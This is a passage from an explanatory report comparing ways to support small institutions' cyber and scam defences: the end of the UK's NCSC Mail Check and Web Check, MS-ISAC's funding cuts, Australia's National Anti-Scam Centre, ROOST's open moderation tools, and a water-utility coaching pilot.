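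Companies selling replacements for Mail Check and Web Check disagree about how much users have lost, and all of them stand to gain customers. Red Sift's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes* says the market has matured and quotes the NCSC's view that it often offers "the same if not better" services. Report URI's *When Free National Security Tooling Goes Away* calls the closure the loss of a public safety net and warns that some organisations may not realise what they depended on. It also says Report URI's product replaces most of Mail Check but only one part of Web Check. That claim is more believable because it could cost the company sales.

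A better objection follows from Martin's point about the tax office. Companies sell protection to whoever expects to lose money without it. When a criminal forges a charity's address, the donor loses the money. The charity may lose some goodwill, but it has much less reason to pay for protection. Only 17% of the richest charities had a strict DMARC rule while the NCSC's help was free. Charging for help seems unlikely to raise that number, but a free dashboard hadn't raised it very far either. All 44 central government departments that the NCSC tracked reached a strict rule, but they had an official requirement and a support team working with them directly.

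The NCSC has since returned to something closer to Levy's plan. In 2026 Netcraft began running the NCSC's Proactive Notifications service, which looks for security flaws across Britain's part of the internet and contacts the owners of affected systems, including those who never signed up. Owners still have to fix the flaws, and they could easily mistake the warning for a scam, as residents may have done with the air district's emails. Netcraft says the work has an experimental design. If it compares owners who received a warning with similar owners who didn't, it could show how much unrequested warnings help, without the selection effect that makes the Mail Check and Early Warning results hard to interpret.

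## The case for sharing information through a common centre

An information-sharing centre, or ISAC (short for information sharing and analysis center), collects reports of attacks from its members and sends back warnings and advice. Those reports can include information the NCSC would not find by scanning the internet, such as the bank details criminals have already put on another charity's fake invoice.

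### How one report protects other members

Suppose a clerk in an American county office receives an email with a link to a fake login page and forwards it to the county's ISAC. An analyst opens the link on an isolated machine and records indicators, which are machine-readable signs of an attack that the attacker is likely to reuse, such as the domain name, the server's IP address and the fingerprint of any attached file. The analyst also has to check that the indicators don't belong to legitimate services, because blocking a big hosting company's address could cut members off from thousands of ordinary websites. The ISAC then sends members a written alert and a list of indicators for their security software. If a school district loads the list before its own copy of the email arrives, its filter will block the fake page when a teacher clicks the link.

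Sharing information helps only if attackers reuse things like domains, as mass phishing campaigns often do. But the thieves who robbed Surfside Beach may well have registered their look-alike domain for that one theft, in which case no other town could have reported it first.

Members also need some capacity of their own to act on a warning. Someone has to read the alert, decide whether it applies and change the filter, which in a small town may mean ringing an IT contractor. If the email has already arrived, someone has to find out who clicked, which is possible only if the town keeps records.

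Warnings also have to arrive quickly. CISA's *State, Local, Tribal and Territorial Security Operations Center/Information Sharing and Analysis Center* lists a weekly report of malicious domains and addresses among the products members receive. If more than half of phishing pages disappear within an hour, as Netcraft says, a weekly list is of little use against them, though it may help against servers that criminals keep for longer. A town without technical staff will probably gain most from a filtering name service like Britain's Protective DNS, which applies new indicators automatically once it is set up.

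### An American centre that had to start charging

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States. Its members include cities, counties, school districts, libraries, public hospitals and police departments. Surfside Beach could join, but charities and volunteer forums can't.

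Membership includes threat alerts, a round-the-clock security operations centre, help after an attack, domain name filtering, network sensors and forums where members compare notes. The centre also sends some warnings without waiting for a member to report anything. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026), written by the MS-ISAC executive in charge of strategy, describes the centre's response after war with Iran began in 2026. Nearly 3,700 people joined a call about Iranian threats on 3 March, and the next day staff looked for likely targets on local government networks and warned 57 organisations in under an hour.

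All this was free for about two decades because the federal government paid for it. Other ISACs are funded by members' dues, but Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources* explains that governments, unlike companies, can't raise prices to cover the cost. The money came through a $48.5 million-a-year agreement with the Department of Homeland Security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew about $1 million and effectively closed a subgroup for election offices. In March it cut another $10 million, and on 30 September it let the agreement expire. The Center for Internet Security spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running.

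From October 2025, the cheapest membership, for bodies with annual budgets under $25 million, cost $1,495 a year, more than twice the price of the $660 mail plan in the fake-invoice example. States can also buy one membership that covers all their local governments.

MS-ISAC's membership then fell by 70%, from 18,574 on the day the federal funding ended to 5,618 by June 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that month. About half of the remaining members were local bodies that belonged because their state had paid for everyone. Washington State dropped out because of a budget deficit, which left nearly 500 local bodies without cover.

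The smallest governments can ask for a discount or a free membership. Of the 1,592 members in the cheapest tier, 254 (16%) were receiving one in June. That figure excludes small governments that had already left, some of which may never have applied. In Route Fifty's *'It's not over'*, Kizzee described a hardship waiver that lasts for the first year, so one granted in October 2025 would have run out in October 2026.

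The headcount probably overstates the loss of access in some places and understates it in others. Government Technology reported that Texas bought a statewide membership through November 2026, which opened the services to more than 6,000 public bodies. That is more than MS-ISAC's entire membership in June, so many eligible Texan bodies can't have enrolled. A free service reaches only those who sign up, as Britain found with Mail Check. But MS-ISAC's membership in June still included thousands of governments that had neither paid nor cancelled. It had only just begun to remove them, starting with those that used it least.

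### Was the centre redundant?

The Trump administration called MS-ISAC's services redundant. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that had managed the funding, said that moving to direct support would strengthen accountability and give local governments more responsibility. It offered them free scans for security flaws, phishing assessments, regional advisers, regular calls and access to federal grants.

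There was some overlap, since both organisations offered vulnerability scanning, and the federal version is free. It is also fair to ask why national taxpayers should cover a wealthy state's membership. But a regional adviser and a regular call do not replace an operations centre that watches members' networks at night. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive anonymously that the agency had "nothing new" to offer soon in place of the lost services. Robert Beach, the technology chief of Cocoa, Florida, said that more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributes comes from MS-ISAC. Beach sits on MS-ISAC's executive committee, so the figure needs some caution, but if it is roughly right, CISA was relying on the service that the administration called redundant.

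The grants were an odd offer because, a month earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had barred local governments from spending them on MS-ISAC membership.

John Gilligan, the chief executive of the Center for Internet Security, argued that governments wouldn't spend scarce money on membership if it duplicated something free. By the same reasoning, the 70% who left didn't think it was worth the fee, but many of them couldn't pay or had already passed their budgets for the year. Kentucky's departure is better evidence, because the state left after reviewing its own security programmes and concluding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment", though it gave no figures. A state with a capable security team may well be right about its own agencies, but membership could still be worth the fee for a rural school district in the same state.

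A fee also leads each government to consider only its own benefit. A town that expects to lose $5,000 a year to attacks comes out slightly ahead if a $1,495 membership prevents 30% of the loss. A library district that expects to lose $500 a year would lose money by joining, even though its reports might protect the town. This is the best argument for a subsidy, because the library's membership is worth more to everyone combined than to the library alone.

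### Is the intelligence as good as before?

Gilligan told Cybersecurity Dive in June 2026 that the centre was getting "as good quality threat information as we have in the past". Losing 70% of its members need not reduce its information by the same share, because much of it comes from equipment that sends data automatically. This equipment includes about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, and those numbers had dipped only slightly.

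With fewer members to report campaigns, the centre could miss more of the small ones while noticing large ones as well as before. Suppose a campaign reaches 1% of members and one recipient in fifty reports it. With 18,574 members, about 186 would receive it, and the chance that at least one reports it is 98%. With 5,618 members, about 56 would receive it, and the chance drops to 68%. If the campaign reaches 10% of members, somebody will almost certainly report it in both cases. The members the centre lost are also disproportionately likely to be poor and small, so it may now know less about what criminals try on places like them.

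Gilligan conceded in October 2025 that quality might drop a little. Since then he has mostly cited the amount of data and the number of reports published, which don't show whether the warnings are still as useful. Even if they are, thousands fewer organisations receive them. Kizzee promised a free programme, MS-ISAC Connect, to let any public body attend events and see the centre's data, but the details were unsettled in early 2026.

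The centre has also cut staff, and new members now take a self-guided tour of a website instead of meeting a person. This probably matters little to a state agency, but a town clerk who has never seen a list of indicators may need a person's help more than the list itself.

### No measured effect on incidents

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often members and similar non-members suffer successful attacks. The available figures describe activity or use. No public account shows how many recipients of the 57 warnings sent in under an hour acted on them or would otherwise have been attacked. In a National Association of Counties survey, 78% of responding counties used MS-ISAC in some way, according to Government Technology, though counties that use it may have been more likely to respond. Kizzee cites a study that valued the services at more than $200,000 for a single organisation,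 but that is what they would cost to buy, and a small town would never have bought most of them.

Comparing governments that kept paying with those that did not would be misleading, since those that kept paying are probably richer and better organised. Washington State offers a fairer test, because its 500 local bodies lost their cover through the state's deficit, not their own neglect. Researchers could compare them with similar bodies in neighbouring Oregon, which in February 2026 was paying, or about to pay, for full coverage.

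Even that would need good incident records, and the cuts have made these harder to get. Governments that leave MS-ISAC may stop telling it about attacks, so its count could fall while attacks rise. In June 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps run the grants, also stopped requiring recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, a self-assessment of their defences. FEMA may introduce a replacement.

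### What has changed since June 2026

By November, sixteen states had bought memberships covering every level of government, up from fifteen in June, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The association reported that MS-ISAC still had no federal funding.

The rule on grants has changed more. On 16 June, FEMA allowed recipients to buy the centre's services one at a time if they followed federal purchasing rules, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. It still excluded membership, because it couldn't tell how much of the fee paid for each service. By mid-October, state and local governments could use the grants for both membership and services, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

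That makes the grant programme more important, but its future is also uncertain. States must pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, mostly as services. Bills in both chambers would renew the programme until 2033, and associations of state and local governments have asked for $300 million a year, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026).

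On 8 June, Senator Mark Warner introduced a more direct remedy, the *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would give MS-ISAC $50 million a year, about its former funding, and require it to offer free membership to every eligible government that applies. The centre would have to give priority to governments without security staff and report each year on its membership, its outreach and significant attacks on local governments. The bill doesn't require a comparison of members with non-members, so Congress could keep funding the centre for another decade without learning how many attacks it prevents. The bill went to a committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In July, Warner's office also announced a school cybersecurity bill that would provide $10 million a year for two years and build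 on MS-ISAC's services (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing threat data, but a stopgap keeps that protection in place only until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. If the protection lapses, companies' lawyers may advise them to share less.

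### An Australian centre for scams

MS-ISAC was built for attacks on computers, and members' software uses its indicators to decide what to block. A fake invoice contains much less that the software can use. The most reusable detail may be the thief's bank account, which a bank can block but a town can't.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, has run the National Anti-Scam Centre since July 2023. A person or business can report a scam to the centre's Scamwatch service without joining anything. The centre picks out the details that criminals may use again and sends each to a company that can block it. By the end of 2025 it had more than 40 data-sharing arrangements with banks, phone companies, online platforms, cryptocurrency exchanges, police and others. The table shows its main referrals in 2025, from the centre's *Targeting scams*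 (2026).

| What the centre passed on | Number | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected scam websites | More than 8,400 | A takedown contractor, which removed more than 7,500 |
| Suspected scam addresses on Facebook | More than 7,000 | Meta, to investigate |
| Gmail addresses and advertisements | 844 and 2,098 | Google, to investigate |
| Phone numbers and text-message sender names | 4,246 and 921 | Phone companies, to disrupt |
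| Cryptocurrency wallets | 1,548 | Exchanges and police, to investigate or block |

The centre estimates that the website removals prevented A$89.4 million in losses, or about A$12,000 per site removed, based on the average loss reported for each site. That is probably too high, because a site may have done most of its damage by the time somebody reports it, and criminals can put the same page up at a new address.

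For some problems, the centre sets up a temporary task group of officials, police and companies, which it calls a fusion cell. One on job scams removed more than 29,000 social media accounts and 1,850 fake job advertisements, and disrupted more than 800 cryptocurrency wallets. Another, on romance scams, set up ways for members to share details of suspicious payments before the money leaves, referred 1,004 suspect transactions for investigation or blocking, and wrote guides for bank staff, police and carers. By combining information that no member has alone, these groups can recognise that a fake profile on a dating site and an unusual bank transfer may be part of the same scam.

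Sharing information can also help a centre warn victims directly. After police raided a scam operation in Manila, Australia's federal police gave the centre the contact details of people it had targeted. The centre then warned more than 5,000 of them, including some who may already have been sending money. A filter could not have done this, because the victims thought they were talking to a friend or partner. But as with Britain's unrequested warnings, some people may have taken the message for a scam, and the centre does not report how many stopped paying.

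### Did Australian losses fall because of the centre?

Australians reported losing A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022, and 29.7% less in 2025, a comparison that ACCC highlights.

| Year | Reported losses | Change | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion | | Rules on blocking scam calls already in force |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion | +72% | |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion | –13% | First full year of rules on scam texts; the centre opens in July |
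| 2024 | A$2.0 billion | About –25% | The centre's first full year |
| 2025 | A$2.18 billion | +7.8% | Parliament passes the Scams Prevention Framework in February |

It is reasonable to credit the centre with some of the fall in losses, because the largest drop came in its first full year. But losses had begun falling in 2023, when the centre existed for only half the year, and they rose in 2025, when it was referring far more websites and phone numbers than before. Losses in 2025 were also about a fifth higher than in 2021.

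The strongest rival explanation is blocking by phone companies, which stopped nearly 493 million scam calls and 153 million scam texts in 2025. Reports of scams that began with a call were 73.7% below their 2021 level, and reports of those that began with a text fell by 73.5% between 2023 and 2025. The centre's 4,246 phone numbers are far fewer than the calls and texts blocked, although one number can make many calls. Banks also added checks, and the financial intelligence agency limited cash transactions at cryptocurrency machines to A$5,000. It estimates that 85% of the machines' heaviest users were scam victims under pressure or people moving criminal money.

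Some of the change may come from how losses are recorded. The total combines five sources, and the centre has to remove duplicates. In 2025, the body that supplies bank data stopped identifying which banks its reports came from, and the centre advises caution in comparing that source's 2025 figures with those for 2024. The rise in 2025 did not come from the five largest types of scam, whose combined losses fell by about A$133 million. Losses in the catch-all "other" category rose by A$290 million, which could reflect new kinds of scam or a change in how banks label scams.

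Even so, the 2025 figures are worrying for small institutions. Reports involving a loss rose by 11.2%, while the median loss reported to Scamwatch fell from A$500 to A$400. Under Murphy and Stone's economics, cheaper attacks would lead to more victims losing smaller amounts, though people may also have become more willing to report small losses.

Losses from payment redirection scams, which include fake invoices, rose 9.3% to A$166.8 million, while losses from investment and romance scams fell. Australian banks are introducing a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns if they differ. It would stop the charity from paying the fake invoice, unless the thief's account had a similar name or the office manager ignored the warning. The check came too late to explain much of the earlier fall, since the banks began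 promoting it nationally only in late 2025.

From January to March 2026, Scamwatch received 17.8% fewer reports than a year earlier, and reported losses fell 17% to A$76.7 million, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. Including reports to police and removing duplicates, losses came to A$248.3 million. That figure isn't comparable with a quarter of the 2025 total because it excludes bank data, although the centre understands that banks saw a similar decline. The centre warns against reading too much into one quarter. That quarter, 5,834 scam sites were taken down, about three times the quarterly average for 2025 if the centre counted them the same way. Australia's takedown totals are as hard to interpret as Britain's.

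### Information without a duty to act

A centre can tell a company about a scam account, but that alone doesn't oblige the company to close it. Consumer groups regard this as the main flaw in the Australian approach. In the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Wrong direction*, they say that victims bear 95% of the losses and that at least 30% of victims never report them. They want binding duties on companies to prevent scams, and a simple route to compensation when companies fail to meet them.

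Ciaran Martin's point about the British tax office applies here too. Even with good information, a bank or platform has little reason to act if only the customer loses money. Having to compensate the customer would give it one. Referring 7,000 Facebook addresses to Meta "for further investigation" also leaves Meta to decide how hard to look.

The groups are right that losses rose in 2025, but they leave out the much larger fall over the previous two years, when most of these measures were voluntary or limited to phone companies. Binding duties also have drawbacks. A bank that must refund every fraud may delay or refuse unusual payments, and small charities make many of these, such as a yearly payment to a new supplier. Liability could still be the better choice, depending on how the rules treat a bank that took sensible precautions.

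Australia has already accepted the principle of sharing information through a common centre. The Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, provides for much more sharing of intelligence. It also sets general duties, but these apply to a sector only once the government designates it, and detailed codes have to spell out what companies must do. In March 2026, the National Anti-Scam Centre still expected the government to designate banks, phone companies and digital platforms "shortly", and consumer groups were complaining that the codes were unfinished. Online platforms meanwhile had a voluntary code with 38 commitments.

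The proposed rules for platforms also leave out email providers, dating apps and online marketplaces, according to Andy Kelly of the consumer group CHOICE. Email was the most common way for scammers to make contact in early 2026, with 16,759 of Scamwatch's 45,816 reports, or 37%. Under the proposal, the bank that handles payment of a fake invoice would be legally required to help prevent the fraud, but the email provider that delivered the invoice would not.

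## The case for free shared tools for small sites

A centre can send out a list of scam web addresses, but the site receiving it needs software that can load the list and block those addresses. Roth and Lai found in *Securing Federated Platforms* (2024) that moderators on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, had no built-in way to do this in early 2024. Supporters of shared tools think small sites should get such software free and ready-made.

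### What large platforms have

Trust and safety is the work of finding and acting on abuse on an online service. Large platforms support this work with several connected systems. A rules engine applies instructions such as "hold any post with three links from an account less than a day old". Classifiers, which are models trained on examples, estimate how likely a post is to be spam, harassment or something else the platform bans. Hash matching compares uploaded files with a list of known harmful ones. Uncertain cases go to a review queue, where a person looks at the post and the account's history and decides what to do. An appeals process lets users have a decision checked.

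Hash matching reduces an image to a short string of digits called a hash. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the image. Suppose each hash has 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated images would differ in about 128 places, so a platform could treat any pair that differs in 30 or fewer as the same image and rarely be wrong. Sites can share hashes without passing on the images, which is essential for child abuse material. But a new image has no match until somebody identifies it and adds its hash to the list.

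Engineers who build these systems at one company often have to start again at the next, and may get only halfway before moving to another project, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025). Buying from a supplier is also risky. Twitter bought the safety startup Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers half an hour after announcing the deal. One of them, the chat service Discord, had to build its own system. A forum run by two volunteers can't do that, so it has no system or uses a spreadsheet.

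### ROOST and its backers

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is an American nonprofit that launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Platformer reported that it had $27 million in funding from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, while ROOST says $28 million. Its software is open source, so anyone can read, use and change the code for free.

Supporters of free shared tools compare them with free cybersecurity programs of the 1990s such as Snort, which detects network intrusions, and OpenSSL, which encrypts data. These programs spared companies from writing their own. Their open code also helped defenders find and fix flaws, though many people worried that attackers would study it. But a handful of poorly funded people maintained OpenSSL, and a serious flaw known as Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014.

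Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, describes its products as "tools for your rules" on Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, a podcast episode from June 2026. ROOST leaves several jobs to others, including new detection models and identity checks. It has three main tools:

- Osprey, a rules engine that Discord donated, finds patterns of abuse across many events.
- Coop handles review and enforcement. ROOST bought the code from the startup Cove in 2025 with philanthropic money, and rebuilt it so that sites could run it themselves.
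- Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which Meta created, does the hash matching. ROOST has connected it to Coop and hosts regular help sessions for new users.

### A suspected bot on a small forum

Suppose the residents' forum from the earlier example has installed all three tools. An account that used to post about bin collections has started posting that nobody on its street wants the homeless shelter.

1. Whenever someone signs up or posts, the forum's software sends Osprey a record of the event, such as the account's age, its network address and any links.
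2. Osprey checks the record against rules that people have written. One of Bluesky's rules, about 20 lines long, labels a new account as a spammer if it comes from a high-risk country and uses a domain known for T-shirt spam. The forum might instead label new accounts that share a network address with a banned one. Osprey can keep the label on the account for later rules to use.
3. The forum also sends each post to Coop, which has its own simpler rules and can ask outside classifiers for a score. The post about the shelter is polite, so a classifier for harassment or violence would probably score it low.
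4. Hasher-Matcher-Actioner compares the account's profile picture with the pictures of bots the moderators have already banned. It would catch a reused photo but not a newly generated face.
5. A member reports the account. Coop puts the report in the review queue, where a moderator sees the post, the account's history and any related reports.
6. The moderator chooses an action, and Coop sends the instruction to the forum's software, which carries it out. Coop records the decision, and if the account's owner appeals, the appeal returns to the moderators as a new case.

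This is much better than a spreadsheet. But step 2 helps only if the bot's operator reused an address, and step 4 only if they reused a picture. If the operator is more careful, the forum depends on a member becoming suspicious, and the moderator still has to work out whether the account belongs to a real neighbour with an unpopular opinion.

Osprey and Coop also still worked separately when Coop 1.0 came out in June, so a moderator would have had to check both. ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* explains that most sites start with Coop and add Osprey as they grow. For a forum this small, Coop's own rules would probably be enough.

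### Who uses the tools

Bluesky, a social network with about 39 million users in September 2025, is the best-documented user of Osprey. Each day, the software processes more than 45 million events there and takes over 100,000 automatic actions, according to Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*. Bluesky's analysts can now write rules without waiting for an engineer, and they produce 22 a month, up from 13. These figures show that Osprey can handle heavy traffic, but they don't measure how often its actions were right. Discord processes "orders of magnitude" more events than Bluesky, according to Blaede and Bertucio's *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*. Matrix.org, which supports an open messaging network, is also adopting Osprey.

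Kyodo, a messaging app that began as a passion project, is closer to what most people would call small. It has six reviewers, although its users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), the app's older, home-made system could group reports only by user, which left a growing backlog. With Coop, the team reviewed about 5,600 cases in one week. In under two weeks, it sent 19 reports of child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

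Smaller organisations also use Coop, including independent newsrooms, fandom communities and nonprofits, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). ROOST can't count them all, because anyone can install the software without telling ROOST. The users it names are bigger, and none is a forum with two unpaid moderators. Its project description, *Coop*, lists Kyodo, the office software company Notion and the safety company Musubi.

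### The cost in servers and hours

Coop is free, and version 1.0 needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, down from 20. Alex Garnett of Bluesky, who hosted the Off Protocol episode, put the cost of a suitable server at about $10 a month. Kyodo pays $260 a month for servers and related services. ROOST says this is 60% less than the alternatives, which would put them at about $650 a month.

Nobody seems to have published the staff hours, so these are rough estimates. If each of Kyodo's 5,600 cases took one minute, the six reviewers would each spend about 16 hours a week on them. A residents' forum with 20 reports a week, at three minutes each, would need only an hour of review a week. It would also need someone to install updates and fix faults. A contractor doing this for two hours a month at $75 an hour would cost $1,800 a year, compared with $120 for the server.

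Installing a shared tool takes additional work. Kyodo switched fully to Coop within two weeks of first experimenting with it, but it had its own engineers, who had already rebuilt their old system around Coop's design. They still ran into trouble because the documentation was incomplete, and volunteers from the ROOST community helped them find the errors.

### Networks that volunteers run

Mastodon is a federated network, in which many independent servers exchange posts through a common protocol, much as email providers do. Each server has its own moderators, who can delete accounts on their own server but can only hide accounts on other servers.

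Roth, who used to run trust and safety at Twitter, and Lai compared the documented policies and tools of 12 platforms. They also interviewed 32 people in three groups, including 13 who developed, ran or moderated federated services. The table shows some of what they found in early 2024.

| Capability | Facebook | Reddit | Bluesky | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can report posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
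| Automated enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocking harmful links | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hash matching for images and video | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules on fake or coordinated accounts | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Cutting off a whole server | Not applicable | Not applicable | No | Yes |

Federated networks developed the approach in the last row themselves. When one server hosts persistent abuse, others can refuse to exchange posts with it, as many did with the extremist platform Gab. Moderators also warn one another under the hashtag #fediblock, but they find it hard to judge an accusation without seeing the behaviour themselves. One interviewee warned that hostile groups could use shared blocklists to silence minorities.

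Money was the other barrier, because most federated services depend on donations, while a state-backed operation can create tens or hundreds of thousands of fake accounts a month. Roth and Lai expected the software to improve, but they pointed out that rules stop working as attackers adapt, so somebody has to keep revising them.

Open-source tools were one of their four recommendations, and ROOST launched a year later. Bluesky has gained the most, but it is a company with engineers. In 2024 its moderators couldn't block harmful links. Now its T-shirt rule acts on accounts that use a known spam domain.

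Volunteer-run servers have changed less. At a conference for free software developers in 2026, Evan Prodromou, who co-wrote the protocol that Mastodon uses, called their moderation "very manual, artisanal". He said this was partly deliberate, because LGBTQ people and political dissidents on these networks had seen automated systems work against them elsewhere. In a room of about thirty people there, two raised their hands when Blaede asked who knew the field of trust and safety (*T&S Across the Fediverse*, 2026). Blaede, who works for ROOST, found a lot of interest in its tools, and several federated platforms plan to connect to Coop. Running Coop makes little sense for a server with one family on it, so developers are working on a standard that would let many tiny servers share a moderation provider, though somebody would have to pay for that provider.

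### Free software still needs an engineer

ROOST's *Deployment*, a guide that seems to predate Coop 1.0, lists three databases to connect, a sample organisation with default passwords to clean up, and many settings that an administrator can change only in the database. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that the June release simplified installation and moved several of those settings to an ordinary menu. Osprey's rule language also takes time to learn. Shen's *Osprey 1.1.0* describes early work on letting people ask Osprey questions in plain language.

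A bigger problem in June was that Coop had no ready-made way to take in a site's posts, as Garnett pointed out. Each forum would have to write its own code to send posts to Coop and carry out Coop's decisions, which is the kind of repeated work ROOST wants to end. The best solution is probably for the makers of forum software to write this code once. Julian Lam, a co-founder of the forum software NodeBB, praised ROOST at the same conference. If NodeBB built the connection, every NodeBB forum could use it.

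A site can also pay for a hosted version of Coop, and ROOST's *Coop* page lists one from Musubi. The host runs the servers, but the site still has to connect its own software and find someone to review the cases.

### Each site writes its own rules

ROOST supplies no standard set of rules, and a bad rule can do harm. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL because its profanity filter reacted to four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Many volunteer sites also lack detailed rules. Roth and Lai found that the rules on federated servers were often short statements of principle.

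Sites can now borrow moderation rules. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content, has offered its policies for use with ROOST's tools, and ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), the announcement of an online workshop, mentions ready-made "policy packs". Musubi's PolicyLM, a small open model, reads a site's own policy and scores each post from 0 to 1 in several categories, which suits communities that distrust other people's rules. PolicyLM is less useful against undisclosed AI. r/ChangeMyView already banned undisclosed AI, but a model given only a well-argued comment has little evidence of who wrote it.

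### The funders are large technology companies

OpenAI helps fund ROOST and provides a free classifier that Coop can use, but it also sells models that could write the bot's posts. Sites could come to depend on companies whose products add to the problem.

Open code limits this risk. If OpenAI withdrew its classifier, sites would lose one source of scores but keep Coop, whereas Smyte's customers lost the whole service. Privacy is a more immediate concern. ROOST says all of Kyodo's safety data stays within Kyodo's systems, but its diagram of the same installation shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's service. A site that wants to keep its members' posts on its own systems would have to drop that check or run an open model on its own hardware.

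The larger risk may be that funders lose interest. Britain closed Mail Check, the American government stopped paying for MS-ISAC, and a nonprofit's grants can end too. More than 50 people have contributed to Coop, but security fixes need someone whose job is to make them, and in May 2026 ROOST had not yet hired full-time engineers for its development team.

### Fluent text from AI

Coop's first releases focused on child safety, and the first rules Bluesky wanted in Osprey included one against spam. Both problems involve material that software can match, such as a known image or a domain. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that newly made abuse images match no existing hash. A comment that a language model has just written doesn't match one either.

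A classifier for AI text would have trouble too, because most members of a forum are real. Suppose a neighbourhood forum has 2,000 members, 10 of them bots, and a detector catches 90% of the bots but wrongly flags 2% of the real members. It would flag 9 bots and about 40 real members.

Osprey can flag accounts for their behaviour instead of their wording. An account that posts around the clock, or ten accounts that sign up from one address, will stand out however well written their posts are. This works better on Bluesky than on a forum with a single bot. Each site runs its own copy of the tools on its own data, so the moderators of two forums targeted by the same bot won't know unless they talk to each other. In its roadmap, ROOST expects attackers who use AI to rely on groups of related accounts and changing sequences of behaviour. It proposes a common way to define these patterns, which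 would be a first step towards sharing them, but Osprey and Coop don't have it yet.

ROOST doesn't seem to have published any result on how well its tools catch AI-written manipulation. The closest figure is from Kyodo, where Coop automatically handled 99 cases in one week because they matched known chatbots. That is under 2% of the week's cases, and it doesn't measure how well Coop catches chatbots that Kyodo didn't know. In November 2026 ROOST began independent research into how accurately tools detect child abuse images. A similar study of manipulation could recruit forums whose members agree to have undisclosed AI accounts among them for a few months, give Coop to half the forums, and count how many of the accounts the moderators find.

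## The case for paid-for standards and hands-on help

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks small institutions in general are shorter of people than of software. In *Project Kaleidoscope*, its director, Cleaveland (2026), called the problem "more about humans than it is about technology" and argued that free tools can't solve it alone. She would put more money into volunteers, shared security centres and advisers who travel between small organisations. She also chairs the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, whose members supply some of that help.

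### Coaches for water utilities

Cleaveland's main evidence is a pilot in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security programme as those that worked alone. The Cyber Readiness Institute, which offers free security training, ran the pilot from 2023 to 2025 with Microsoft's sponsorship. At each utility, one employee took lessons on passwords, software updates, phishing and file storage, wrote an incident response plan and trained the other staff. The coaching, also free, consisted of regular meetings with that employee. The institute expected the programme to take about six weeks, but most utilities needed much longer.

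Of the 72 utilities that began, 43 finished. Twelve chose not to have a coach. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports completion rates of 76.7% with a coach and 23.3% without one.

Those rates don't fit the counts. If 60 utilities had coaches, 76.7% of them would be 46, more than the 43 that finished altogether, and no whole number out of the 12 without coaches comes to 23.3%. The two percentages add up to exactly 100, so they are probably shares of the 43 finishers, 33 with a coach and 10 without. In that case, 55% of the coached utilities finished (33 of 60) and 83% of the others did (10 of 12), which reverses the claim. With only 12 uncoached utilities, that gap could easily be chance. The institute may have counted in some way that Microsoft doesn't explain, but the published numbers can't support the claim that coached utilities were three times as likely to finish.

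The claim has spread anyway. Cybersecurity Dive repeated the two rates, and the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap* described the completion rates as "over 300% higher", which would mean more than four times as high.

Even correct counts wouldn't show what coaching does, because the utilities chose whether to have a coach. One that turned down a coach might have been confident enough to finish alone, or too busy to finish at all. Finishing also doesn't show that a utility can resist an attack. None of the utilities that answered the pilot's survey reported a ransomware attack during the pilot, so there were no reported attacks to compare.

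Other parts of the pilot support Cleaveland better. Asked why a utility might not act on its training, 26 respondents named a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance. Some respondents worked at utilities with a single employee. Respondents named staff and money almost equally often, which suggests that the need for "people, not tools" is partly a need for money to hire them.

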